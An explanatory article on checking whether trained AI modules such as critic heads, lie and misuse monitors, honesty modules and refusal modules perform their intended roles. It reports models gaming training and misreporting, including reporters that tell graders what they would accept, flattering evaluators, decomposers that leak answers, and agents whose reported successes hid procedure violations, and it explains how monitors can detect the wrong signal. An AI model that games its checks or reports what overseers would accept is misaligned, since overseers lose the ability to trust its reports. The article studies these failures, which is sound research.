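# How to verify that a trained module performs its designated role

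## What it means for a trained module to perform its role

Developers often train one part of an AI system for one job. The part might estimate whether a half-written answer is likely to succeed, flag a lie, report what the system has worked out, or refuse a dangerous request. Verifying such a part means finding out whether it does its intended job or a different one that gave the same results during training. This is difficult because "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks internally. Developers of neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, choose the data and the goal of training, and an automatic procedure determines nearly everything else.

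### Networks, heads and adapters

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The calculation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the layer above. These intermediate numbers are called activations. After training, the weights are the same for every input but the activations change, so anything the network has computed about a particular text must be in the activations.

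Training sets the weights. Developers write a loss, a formula that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent then calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, makes the changes, and repeats this many times.

A head is a small output layer that turns activations into a score or a label. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the products, so its output is *V* = *w* · *h*, where *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the list of weights. Every language model already has a head that produces its token probabilities, and developers can replace it with another. *T1* (2026), a project that trains AI agents to work in a computer terminal, replaced the language-model head on a second full copy of the model with one that outputs a single number.

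An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers can train, and switch on or off, while the original weights stay fixed. A typical adapter adds to the large grids of weights inside each layer. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. To change its effect, the adapter adds the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers. Training changes only these numbers, less than 1% of the original count, and deleting them restores the original model exactly.

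A module is a part of a model that developers can train or switch separately, such as a head, an adapter, or a chosen set of neurons (the individual units inside a layer). Its designated role is the function that developers intend it to compute. "Function" has its mathematical sense of a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, including inputs that nobody has collected. Developers train a module for its role with a targeted loss, which is an objective applied to that module. If the module outputs a number, the loss may be the squared difference between that number and the right one. If it outputs a probability, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 4.6 for 1%.

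### Four kinds of module

Critic heads come from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives rewards and becomes more likely to produce what was rewarded. A long answer may get a single reward at its end, which doesn't show which of its thousands of tokens deserved the credit. A critic head helps assign credit by predicting the expected future reward at each point in the answer. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the plainest version of this role. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the correct value at any point is the probability that the model will succeed if it continues from there. In the simplest setting, the training procedure subtracts this value from the final reward. If the answer succeeds, the next token gets a credit of 0.8 where the critic predicted a 20% chance of success, but only 0.1 where it predicted 90%.

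Monitors are classifiers that flag a named kind of behaviour, such as deception or help with a cyberattack, in a model's text or activations. Those that read activations grew out of probes, small classifiers that researchers train on activations to test whether a property can be read from them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned probes into working safety monitors, partly because a probe takes far less compute to run than a second language model reading the whole conversation.

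An honesty module's job is to make a model report what it has represented internally, including things it would otherwise leave out or deny. The training set can be very small. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answers a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then states whether the answer was true. They hoped that training the model to admit mistakes would also lead it to admit hidden objectives.

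Refusal modules determine when a model should decline a request. Their designated role is to block requests that would hurt someone if fulfilled and let the others through, however the requests are worded.

### Why a low loss leaves the role open

The targeted loss constrains the module's outputs only on the training data. Two functions that give the same outputs on that data have the same loss, however much they differ on other inputs. A rival function is any function other than the designated role that would score about as well on the training data.

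What a module computes is a separate question from how it computes it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) borrow this distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrate it with a cash register, which adds whether it uses decimal or binary, cogs or silicon. A rival function differs from the intended one in what it computes. Suppose a register totals every bill correctly up to 99.99 but drops the hundreds after that. Testing it only on bills below 100 would never distinguish it from a register that adds.

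The same thing happens with a lie detector. Suppose developers collect 2,000 answers from a language model, half of them lies. Most of the lies came from conversations in which the model went along with a user's mistaken opinion, so 95% of the lies agree with the user. Truthful answers in these conversations mostly contradict the user.

| | Agrees with the user | Does not agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
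| Lies | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Truthful answers | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

A perfect lie detector labels all 2,000 answers correctly. An agreement detector, which flags any answer that sides with the user, whether or not it is true, catches 950 lies and clears 970 truthful answers, so it labels 1,920 of the 2,000 correctly, or 96%. A developer would probably be pleased with that score on a hard task. Testing on fresh answers collected in the same way would not reveal the problem, because they would have the same mixture and the agreement detector would again score about 96%.

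The two functions differ on only 80 answers, the 50 lies that contradict the user and the 30 truths that agree. Even a perfect score on the training data would not show that the module detects lies, because it could detect agreement and memorise the 80 exceptions. Human labellers are also most likely to mislabel these 80 answers if they too have come to associate lying with flattery. Suppose they mislabel 50 of the 80 and get everything else right. The true lie detector now disagrees with the labels 50 times and scores 97.5%. The agreement detector disagrees with them 30 times and scores 98.5%, so training on these labels favours it over the lie detector.

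Suppose the developers then use the module on a different kind of lie, in which the model pretends to be unable to do something. If 100 of 1,000 such lies agree with the user, and so do 100 of 1,000 truthful answers, the agreement detector classifies 100 lies and 900 truthful answers correctly. That is half of the total, no better than chance.

The example is made up, but Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had the same worry about real adapters. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, they trained adapters to detect lies and found that these barely beat simple prompting on kinds of lie absent from the training data. They suspected that a detector trained on their flattery cases "may just be learning the agreement pattern".

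There is some reason to hope that training will find the intended function anyway. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that networks fit simple functions first, and that a strong model trained on a weaker model's faulty labels often corrects some of the faults. If the model already has a well-formed concept of honesty, honesty may be the simplest function that fits. But the same preference for simplicity is a problem when the errors are systematic. "Agrees with the user" is a very simple rule, and it removes nearly all of the loss in the invented data.

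An experiment by Harris and colleagues shows that a module can earn about as much reward without performing its role as it would by performing it. They trained an adapter to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, using a reward designed to tolerate flattery. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1, while approving one earned an amount that varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If those amounts are evenly spread, they average 1, so a module that approves everything earns the same average reward as one that checks the sums. After this training, accuracy averaged 51.5% over nine runs, against 52.6% for the model before any training. The model already flattered users before training, and the reward did not favor stopping. When the researchers added a description of the evaluator's leniency to each training prompt, then tested with a description of a strict evaluator, average accuracy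 rose to 73.8%, though the flattery persisted in three of the nine runs.

### The reporter problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, states the difficulty most clearly. It describes a hypothetical vault that holds a diamond and is guarded by an AI controlling many locks, sensors and machines. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. Humans watch the predicted video and approve the actions if it shows the diamond still on its pedestal.

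Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have represented the theft and the picture in some form. So the developers add a second head, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, to the predictor. Its role is to use the same internal calculation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is really there. The developers train it on simple cases in which people can see what happened, and hope that it will also answer correctly in the complicated ones.

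Two different reporters fit this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has represented about the vault into human terms. The human simulator uses the predicted video and the actions to work out what a human who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. On every case that people judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answer and have the same loss. When the picture is in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe. Any human error in the training labels favours the simulator, which reproduces the error, while the translator contradicts it and incurs a higher loss.

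Christiano and colleagues try several kinds of harder training cases to fix this, but they find a new rival for each. In one, a human operator secretly tampers with the camera and supplies the labels. A reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker gets these cases wrong, but one that imitates a very thorough onlooker, who checks for every trick a human could think of, still gets them right. It will fail only later, when the AI exploits some fact about electronics that no human knows. AI assistants can improve the labellers' understanding, but the same problem arises with anything the labellers still don't understand. Christiano and colleagues say this is a worst-case argument. It shows that the training could produce a human simulator but doesn't estimate how often it would.

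Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable given its information. A system with mistaken beliefs can therefore be honest and wrong. They contrast honest systems with evaluation simulators, which give the answer that the grader, human or machine, would accept. They prove that if the grader makes mistakes during training in a pattern the system can learn, every system that remains fully capable under changed conditions will be an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the grader never errs in training but would err somewhere outside it, a training method that does not favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce an evaluation simulator.

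In one of their examples, which is close to everyday practice, a model learns to judge whether code is correct by training on a human engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. Nothing in the data determines whether the model has learned to predict correctness or the engineer's opinion. The two differ when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

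The theorems rule out a guarantee from feedback on behaviour alone. They do not show that training is likely to produce the simulator, and they do not rule out methods that inspect the model's internals or favour one kind of solution over another. They also concern what a training method can guarantee in advance, so a developer can still test a finished module on cases whose answers became known in some other way.

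Experiments on existing models are more encouraging than the theory. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, an early follow-up to the 2021 report, used models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes on the middle layers usually recovered the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability a model assigns to an event in two ways, by inferring it from many of the model's responses and by asking the model once for a number. The single answer had over 90% of the longer procedure's predictive power for the best models, but considerably less for weak models. This result is encouraging for ordinary questions but is weaker evidence about the reporter problem, because it compares a model's outputs with its other outputs, and a model that consistently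 gave the answers its graders would accept could also pass.

### A rival for each module

Each of the four kinds of module has a rival of this sort. For critic heads, the rival is a prediction of the model's average score on the question, which hardly changes as the answer goes right or wrong. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that critics trained in the standard way drift towards such flat predictions.

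Instead of its designated target, a monitor may have learned to detect a surface feature, such as agreement, or to predict the opinion of whoever supplied the labels. The second possibility is easy to overlook when the labeller is a machine. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses training labels from a language model acting as judge, which is a sensible way to get many labels. But a monitor that reproduces the judge's systematic errors as well as its correct judgments will have a lower loss on those labels than one that detects only misuse.

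An honesty module can fit its training by reading the conversation as an outsider would. In the exchanges that Li and colleagues used, for example, someone with a school textbook could tell whether the earlier answer was true without any access to the model. Their trained model also confessed to hidden objectives, which goes beyond checking facts. But the researchers had written those objectives into the model's instructions, so anyone shown those instructions could have named them too. A refusal module could similarly fit its training by reacting to alarming words.

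| Module | Designated role | Rival function | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic head | Chance of success from this point on | Average success on this question | A good answer makes a fatal error halfway |
| Monitor for lies | Flags lies | Flags agreement with the user | A lie that contradicts the user |
| Honesty module | Reports what the model has represented | Reports what a reader of the text would infer | The model has represented a fact that the text does not reveal |
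| Refusal module | Declines harmful requests | Declines requests with alarming words | A question about how to kill a frozen computer program |

The right-hand column shows the practical use of naming a rival. Once developers have written down a specific rival to the designated role, they can look for inputs on which the two give different outputs. Those inputs are more useful than any number of further cases on which the two agree. However, such a test excludes only the rivals somebody thought of.

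### Five claims in one

"The module performs its role" sounds like one statement. It bundles five, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The module's outputs are correct.
2. The outputs come from the intended source.
3. The rest of the system uses them.
4. The module carries nothing beyond its role.
5. All of this holds on new kinds of cases.

The first claim is closest to what the loss measures, but the two can still differ because the loss compares outputs with labels, and the labels may be wrong. A critic head trained on one final reward per answer never receives the correct value for a point partway through the answer. Someone has to establish that value separately to judge how good the critic is.

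The second claim concerns where the output comes from. The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on easy cases, but the first draws on the predictor's representation of the vault while the second guesses what a human would believe. Like the human simulator, an honesty module that infers the right answer from the text alone may be accurate for years and still be useless for its purpose, which is to reveal information that isn't in the text.

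"The rest of the system" in the third claim depends on the module. For a critic head, it is the training procedure that turns values into credit. For a monitor, it may be the software that blocks a flagged answer or a person who reads the alerts. For a refusal module, it is the rest of the network, which has to change its reply. Finding information inside a network does not show that anything depends on it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

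They also recommend three measurements for deciding whether a component is responsible for a behaviour. Necessity is how much of the behaviour disappears when the component is removed. Sufficiency is how much remains when only that component is working, and specificity is how little interventions on it affect other behaviours. These measurements bear directly on the third claim, but a module can pass all three without performing its role, as the agreement detector shows. Suppose it is connected to a filter that blocks flagged answers. The blocking stops when the detector is off and works when the detector alone feeds the filter, and nothing else in the system changes. The detector passes all three tests as the cause of the blocking, although it still detects agreement rather than what its role requires.

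The fourth claim is about leakage, meaning information in a module's output beyond what its role requires. A single yes or no can carry little extra information, but a module that passes several hundred numbers to later layers might transmit the user's political opinions or the customer's identity along with its verdict on deception. Accuracy tests won't reveal this, because the verdict can still be perfectly accurate. Leakage also makes the third claim harder to assess, since later layers may depend heavily on the module because of the extra information.

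The last claim applies to all the others, because each of them might be true of the conversations the developers collected and false of next year's. A new kind of case is a category absent from training, such as pretended inability for a detector trained on flattery, rather than a new example of an old category. The second and fifth claims tend to be true or false together, because a module that draws on the right source is more likely to keep working when surface patterns change. But a critic head may read the right activations and still give poor values for a type of problem on which training never required accuracy.

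So a module can pass some of these tests and fail others, in almost any combination. The agreement detector gives mostly correct outputs on its training data, and the filter uses them, but the detector bases them on the wrong signal and fails on a new kind of lie. A probe might instead read a real internal sign of deception and work on every kind of lie anyone has tried, but have no effect because its score only goes to a log file that nobody opens.

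## Comparing a module's outputs with the correct intermediate answers

The most direct way to check a module is to have people write down what it should output for a sample of inputs, and score its outputs against those answers. This works only if people can interpret the outputs, which they can't do with a list of several hundred activations. Neural module networks suit this check well because their modules pass each other outputs that people can recognise, such as the positions of the dogs in a photograph.

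Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced these networks in 2016 to answer questions about images. A parser turns the question into a short program, and each step runs a small network with a name such as find, filter or count. For "count the black dogs", the program is count(filter[black](find[dogs])). Find runs first and marks the dogs, then filter keeps the black ones, and count returns their number. According to Berlot-Attwell's 2021 review, *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, such systems are appealing because the program also explains the answer step by step, and because developers can hope to recombine the modules for new kinds of question. Both advantages disappear if a module does something other than what its name suggests.

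Training usually supplies only the final answer. Suppose a photograph shows two black dogs and a brown one.

| Step | Intended behaviour | Find has absorbed filter's work |
|---|---|---|
| find[dogs] | All three dogs | The two black dogs |
| filter[black] | The two black dogs | The two black dogs, passed on unchanged |
| count | 2 | 2 |

Both networks answer correctly and have the same loss, but the difference between them matters when a program uses find's output directly. "All the dogs are black" is true if the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs. If find returns only black dogs, the two counts are equal in every photograph, so the network would output "true" for this photograph.

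### The annotated test

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues ran the first systematic test in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020). Earlier researchers had mostly looked at a few outputs by eye. For images, the team used NLVR2, a dataset that tests whether a system can tell if a sentence correctly describes two photographs. Experts drew boxes around the objects each module should select in 536 examples. For text, the team used DROP, a set of questions about passages that often require counting, sorting or arithmetic, and marked the words each module should select in 215 questions. They gave the networks the correct programs during this test so that the parser's mistakes would not count against the modules.

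In the visual networks, an object detector proposes 36 boxes per photograph, and each module gives every box a probability. A box counts as selected if its probability is above 0.5. It matches an annotated box if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Precision *P* is the fraction of selected boxes that match an annotated one, and recall *R* is the fraction of annotated boxes that match a selected one. A module that selects every box has high recall but low precision. The F1 score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), is high only when both are high.

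| Visual network | Accuracy on the sentences | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Lightweight counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Lightweight, with isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Lightweight, with module pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Lightweight, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |
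| Best score the proposed boxes allow | – | 0.89 |

The network with the flexible counting module was almost as accurate as a comparable network without modules, but its modules' outputs were mostly wrong. Their average precision and recall were both 0.39, while their average F1 was only 0.11. F1 can be lower than both because Subramanian and colleagues calculated it for each example and then averaged. If one example has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse, average precision and recall are both 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18 in each example. When the team pooled the boxes from all examples, precision was 0.069, so about 93 of every 100 selected boxes did not match a correct one.

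Some of the penalised boxes partly overlapped an annotated one. When the team stopped penalising boxes with any such overlap, the flexible network's F1 rose to 0.25 and the best network's to 0.62. The gap between the two networks remained large under every scoring method the team tried.

The text modules spread a probability over the words of the passage, so the team measured them differently. For each correct stretch of text, the team added up the probability on its words and took the negative logarithm, then summed these over the stretches, so a lower score is better. If a passage contains two touchdown runs and the find module gives each a probability of 0.5, the score is about 1.4, the best possible for two stretches. If it gives 0.999 to one and 0.001 to the other, the score is about 6.9. The basic network scored 11.2 on average, and 6.5 once the team had also trained some of its modules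 directly on their outputs. The network's question-answering score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The average module score improved clearly, but it doesn't show how close the modules came to perfect, because the best possible score depends on how many stretches each question has.

### Why modules lost their roles, and what helped

One cause was a downstream module with too much capacity. The flexible counting module received the visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities from earlier modules, and it had enough weights to work out much of the answer itself. Errors in find and filter therefore had little effect on the loss, so training did little to correct them. In one example, find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet count returned the right number, three.

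The remedy is to make the count module too simple to do the other modules' work. The simplest version adds up the probabilities, so the count can be right only if the earlier modules' probabilities add up to the right number. But it counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it, and it counts one nonexistent dog if twenty boxes each have a probability of 5%. A lightweight version with fewer than 300 parameters learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore improbable ones, still without access to the image. This version recovered some of the lost accuracy at the same F1.

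A bypass module called extract-answer did similar damage in the text network. It could take an answer straight from the passage without running find, filter or any other module. This helped with questions that the other modules couldn't express, but whenever the parser chose it, the other modules got no training from that question. Removing it improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. These two networks had no correct programs to learn from, which gave the parser more freedom to choose the bypass.

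Removing modules can also make the remaining ones take over their work. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the modules for sorting and comparison, the `find` module had to pick out the longest touchdown rather than all of them, and the module score worsened from 6.5 to 8.4.

The inputs could also carry other modules' information. In modern language networks, the representation of each word depends on the words around it. In "black dogs", the activations for "dogs" also contain information about "black", and find can use it to do filter's job. Berlot-Attwell gives a similar example in which a module meant to look left of a cube learns to look for red things on the left. The remedy was to blank out the other words before calculating each module's input. In one photograph of llamas, the original find module selected none of them, presumably because it was looking for llamas that were eating.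 It found them when the other words were blanked out. Blanking out the words raised the visual F1 from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

Training modules directly on their outputs helped with all of these problems. For the visual network, the team pretrained find and filter on another dataset with labelled objects, using a loss that rewarded high probabilities on the right boxes and low ones elsewhere. With this pretraining and the isolated words, F1 reached 0.47, still only about half of the ceiling. Scores also varied widely between objects. Find scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the data, but 0.05 on safety pins.

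### Whether better modules generalise better

If modules perform their roles, a network should handle new combinations of modules better. Subramanian and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. They trained a text network on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than", supplying the correct programs throughout. Supervising the modules' outputs during training raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3.

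The visual networks showed no such benefit. The tests used longer programs than those in training, programs with more filters, and a pairing of modules that had never appeared together. The network with the worst module outputs tended to generalise best. One possible reason is that even the best modules were wrong often enough for their errors to accumulate, while the flexible counting module could compensate for bad inputs. The results don't confirm this explanation, but they rule out using good performance on new combinations as a substitute for checking the modules.

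*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for a rival function of this kind, which reaches correct labels through concepts with the wrong meaning. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives a driving example for one kind of concept bottleneck model, a network that must predict human-named concepts before its final answer. Such a model can confuse "pedestrian" with "red light". A car has to stop for both, so the mistake doesn't affect the car's decision until that decision depends on which one is there.

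### Tests of multi-step systems in 2025 and 2026

Module networks like those of 2020 are now mainly of historical interest. Developers more often build systems in which a language model uses tools, or several models pass text to each other. The intermediate outputs of these systems are easier to read, but the systems have shown the same failures.

Some models that answer questions about images can crop and enlarge part of a photograph before answering, which is roughly what the find module did. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in large photographs. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether any of the crops contained an object the question asked about. Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with such a crop. Hou and colleagues then trained their own model, also called CodeV, with an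 extra reward for useful crops. Its rate of relevant crops was roughly 1.3 to 2 times that of the other models that regularly used the cropping tool, with no loss of accuracy.

A correct crop is of no use if the model ignores it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing each model's first crop with either one centred on the target or a random one without it, then checking whether the next response recognised what was there. CodeV's responses denied that the target was visible in 87.9% of the crops that contained it, while DeepEyes's responses reported seeing the target in 98.8% of the crops that did not. So rewarding CodeV's intermediate output had taught it to crop the right place but not to recognise what the crop showed.

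Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions are the cause. The answering step still has the whole photograph, much as the flexible counting module had the visual features. If it can answer from the photograph, nothing in the loss requires it to use the crop. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without any cropping rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its false sightings rose from 51.7% to 100%. They then trained a model on questions about small details, using only those it answered better with the correct crop than without. It recognised whether the target was present 94.5% of the time. But when they left out preliminary training on 1,000 worked examples, false sightings went back up to 96.3%. The model therefore needed both questions that required the crop and examples of how to use it.

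In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) report the nearest modern equivalent of `find` absorbing `filter`. One of their systems has a decomposer, which should split a hard question into simpler ones, and a much smaller solver, which should answer them. They trained it with a reward for the final answer only. Accuracy rose by 31 percentage points, but the share of sub-questions that already contained the answer also rose, from 14% to 60%, which left the solver with little to do but copy.

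Cao and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty that kept the effect of each module's role instructions close to what it was at the start. The penalty removed 86% of the accuracy gain on average, which they take as the share of the gain that depended on breaking the role. This figure may be an overestimate, because a penalty can also obstruct legitimate learning, and accuracy partly recovered at the strongest penalty they tested.

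In their second system, a reader is supposed to answer yes-or-no questions from retrieved passages. They tested it by changing a passage so that it implied the opposite answer. Before training, the reader's answer agreed with the changed passage 86% of the time. After training, it agreed 54% of the time, close to the 51% expected if the reader ignored the passage, even though accuracy on ordinary questions had risen.

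When a module stops performing its role, the final score doesn't always improve. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a pair of agents in which one plans and the other carries out the reasoning. After training on final answers, the second agent mostly copied or summarised the planner's text, and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. The paper traces part of the problem to a term in the training formula that favoured exchanges with fewer turns.

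Failures of this kind are common enough to distort benchmark results. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) checked how language-model agents had completed their tasks and found that 27–78% of the reported successes hid a violation of the required procedure.

### Limits of the check

Annotating module outputs is expensive. Subramanian and colleagues had correct programs for 5,772 visual development examples, but experts annotated module outputs for only 536 of them. Hou and colleagues used a judge model for their training reward partly to avoid drawing boxes, which made the reward subject to the judge's mistakes. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker needed no annotated module outputs because they could search the sub-questions for the known final answer. This search detects only sub-questions that give the answer away, so a decomposer could still pass it with useless ones.

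Another easy check is to change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. *SETA* (2026) applies such consistency tests to each component of a larger system without requiring correct answers. For example, mirroring a photograph should mirror the boxes that the "find" module returns. But a "find" module that returns only black dogs would also pass this test.

Some roles have no agreed correct answers. Annotators may disagree about where a patch of grass ends, and there are many good ways to split a question into parts. Nobody can read half of a model's answer and state its exact chance of success, so a critic head needs reference values from repeated sampling. Even in mathematics, *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had to discard four problems because the solutions were too hard for its annotators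 or left them unsure.

When a module receives a wrong input, its output can be scored against the truth or against what the module could have done with that input. In the visual networks, filter multiplies the probabilities from find by its own scores, so it can't recover a dog that find missed, and it loses marks for find's mistake. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound, has an explicit rule to accept a step that only restates or organises an earlier error, but to mark it wrong if it uses the error to reach a further conclusion.

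Finally, a correct output can come from the wrong process. Mang and colleagues found mathematical solutions in which a model made several invalid steps and then suddenly wrote down the right expression. An annotator who checked only that expression would have marked it correct. When they made the model answer these problems without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates 83% of the time. The model could apparently often reach the answer without the derivation, probably partly from memory.

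The same thing can happen with the three dogs. When find returns only the two black ones, filter has nothing to remove, so its output matches the annotation even if it has never learned to recognise black. Giving filter the annotated boxes for all three dogs would reveal this, because it would return all three.

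## Measuring a critic head against sampled outcomes

For a critic head, a computer can supply reference answers that human annotators can't. It runs the model a few hundred times from the same half-written proof and counts how many of the finished proofs are correct. Developers can then compare the critic's prediction with the share that were correct.

### What the critic should predict

For a language model, the state *s* is the question plus the tokens written so far. Its value, *V*(*s*), is the average final reward over many continuations from *s*. If the reward is always 0 or 1, this average is the chance of success.

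A token's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, who developed TPPO, a model solving an equation wrongly claims "The only solution is x=0." The estimated value falls by 0.992 across that claim, so the model loses almost all of its chance of success there.

A value depends on the model as well as the text, because a stronger model may recover from an error that a weaker one can't. As training changes the model, the correct values change too, so the critic's estimates have to change with them.

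PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the best-known training algorithm with a critic, trains it to predict the answer's final reward *R* at every position. For an answer of *T* tokens, with prediction *v*ₜ at position *t*, the loss is

*L* = (1/*T*) Σ (*v*ₜ − *R*)²

In the setting of most experiments below, PPO then gives each token a credit of *R* − *v*ₜ. If *v*ₜ is correct, this credit equals the token's advantage on average, because the reward *R* averages to the value after the token and *v*ₜ is the value before it. GRPO, a popular alternative without a critic, replaces *v*ₜ with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question.

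### Estimating the correct values

To check a critic, developers save it and the model at the same point in training. They cut an answer off partway, have the model write *K* independent continuations, and average the rewards. They then compare the critic's prediction with this average, which is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value.

The estimate has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*), where *p* is the true chance of success and *K* is the number of continuations. At *p* = 0.5, the standard error is 0.11 for 20 continuations, 0.044 for 128 and 0.031 for 256. Precise estimates across many positions therefore require a lot of sampling. To compare two critics at five points in training, Wang and colleagues used 64 questions, 8 answers per question, 9 positions per answer and 128 continuations per position, for a total of 5.9 million continuations across both critics and all five points.

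With these reference values, developers can measure three different things. Absolute error is the average distance between prediction and reference. Ranking is whether the critic gives the highest prediction to the best of several possible next steps. Tracking is whether its predictions rise and fall with the references within one answer. A critic can do well on one and badly on another, as in this invented example:

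| Point in the answer | Sampled value | Flat critic | Optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| After a correct first step | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| After a sign error | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One step later | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average absolute error | – | 0.275 | 0.300 |

The flat critic has the lower error, but its estimates don't show where the answer went wrong. The optimistic critic's estimates do, because they track every change exactly, even though they are always 0.3 too high.

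### Critics that learn the question but not the answer

Researchers had doubts about critics before critics were used in language models. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, found that trained value networks did not fit the true value function. According to *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues also found that subtracting the critic's predictions made the credit only slightly less noisy than subtracting nothing. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, attributed the poor fit to local optima, where small changes to the weights no longer improve it. They searched among perturbed copies of the critic for a better one, and the systems they trained this way learned from less data and earned higher rewards on standard control tasks.

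In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, DeepSeekMath 7B, on competition mathematics. They compared the critic's predictions with reference values estimated from 256 continuations at each reasoning step. At first, few predictions were within 0.05 of the reference, and the share rose to only 65% during training. The critic's errors grew towards the end of an answer. The researchers suspect that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory there, while later steps are more varied.

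The ranking test compared five possible next steps sampled from the same partial answer. Guessing would identify the best one 20% of the time, and the critic stayed near that level for most of training. When several steps are about equally good, even 256 continuations may not show which is best, so some failures are unavoidable. The test was still passable, because the paper's own alternative, which averages nine fresh continuations instead of using a critic, picked the best step with high accuracy.

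The usual training statistic, explained variance (1 − Var(*R* − *v*)/Var(*R*)), did not reveal the problem. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. However, a critic can reach that range just by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. Suppose the model succeeds 95% of the time on half of the questions and 5% of the time on the other half. A critic that predicts 0.95 throughout every answer to an easy question and 0.05 throughout every answer to a hard one has an explained variance of 0.81, even though its predictions don't depend on how the answer is going.

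Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Hista and Numca* that critics come close to doing this. They built the State Value Estimation Benchmark, whose number-heavy mathematics part has about 5,000 partial answers to 1,000 problems. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained a critic on its answers, and compared the critic's predictions with average outcomes over 20 continuations.

| Estimate | Average absolute error |
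|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 answers to the same question | 0.164 |
| Critic, problems absent from its training | 0.161 |
| Critic, problems it trained on | 0.152 |

The critic's predictions were as accurate as the group averages and nearly identical to them. Each group average used 40 answers to the question being tested, while the critic had no answers to draw on for problems absent from its training. Estimating difficulty that well from the text is impressive, but it isn't the critic's designated role.

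The references in this benchmark are noisy, so with 20 continuations even a perfect critic would have an average error of about 0.09 wherever the true value is 0.5. The scores can still be used to compare the critic with the group average, since both are measured against the same references, but they don't show how far the critic is from perfect. Simple sampling did better than both the critic and the group average. In a second experiment with a larger model, averaging two continuations gave an error of 0.133 on this kind of problem, compared with 0.159 for the critic.

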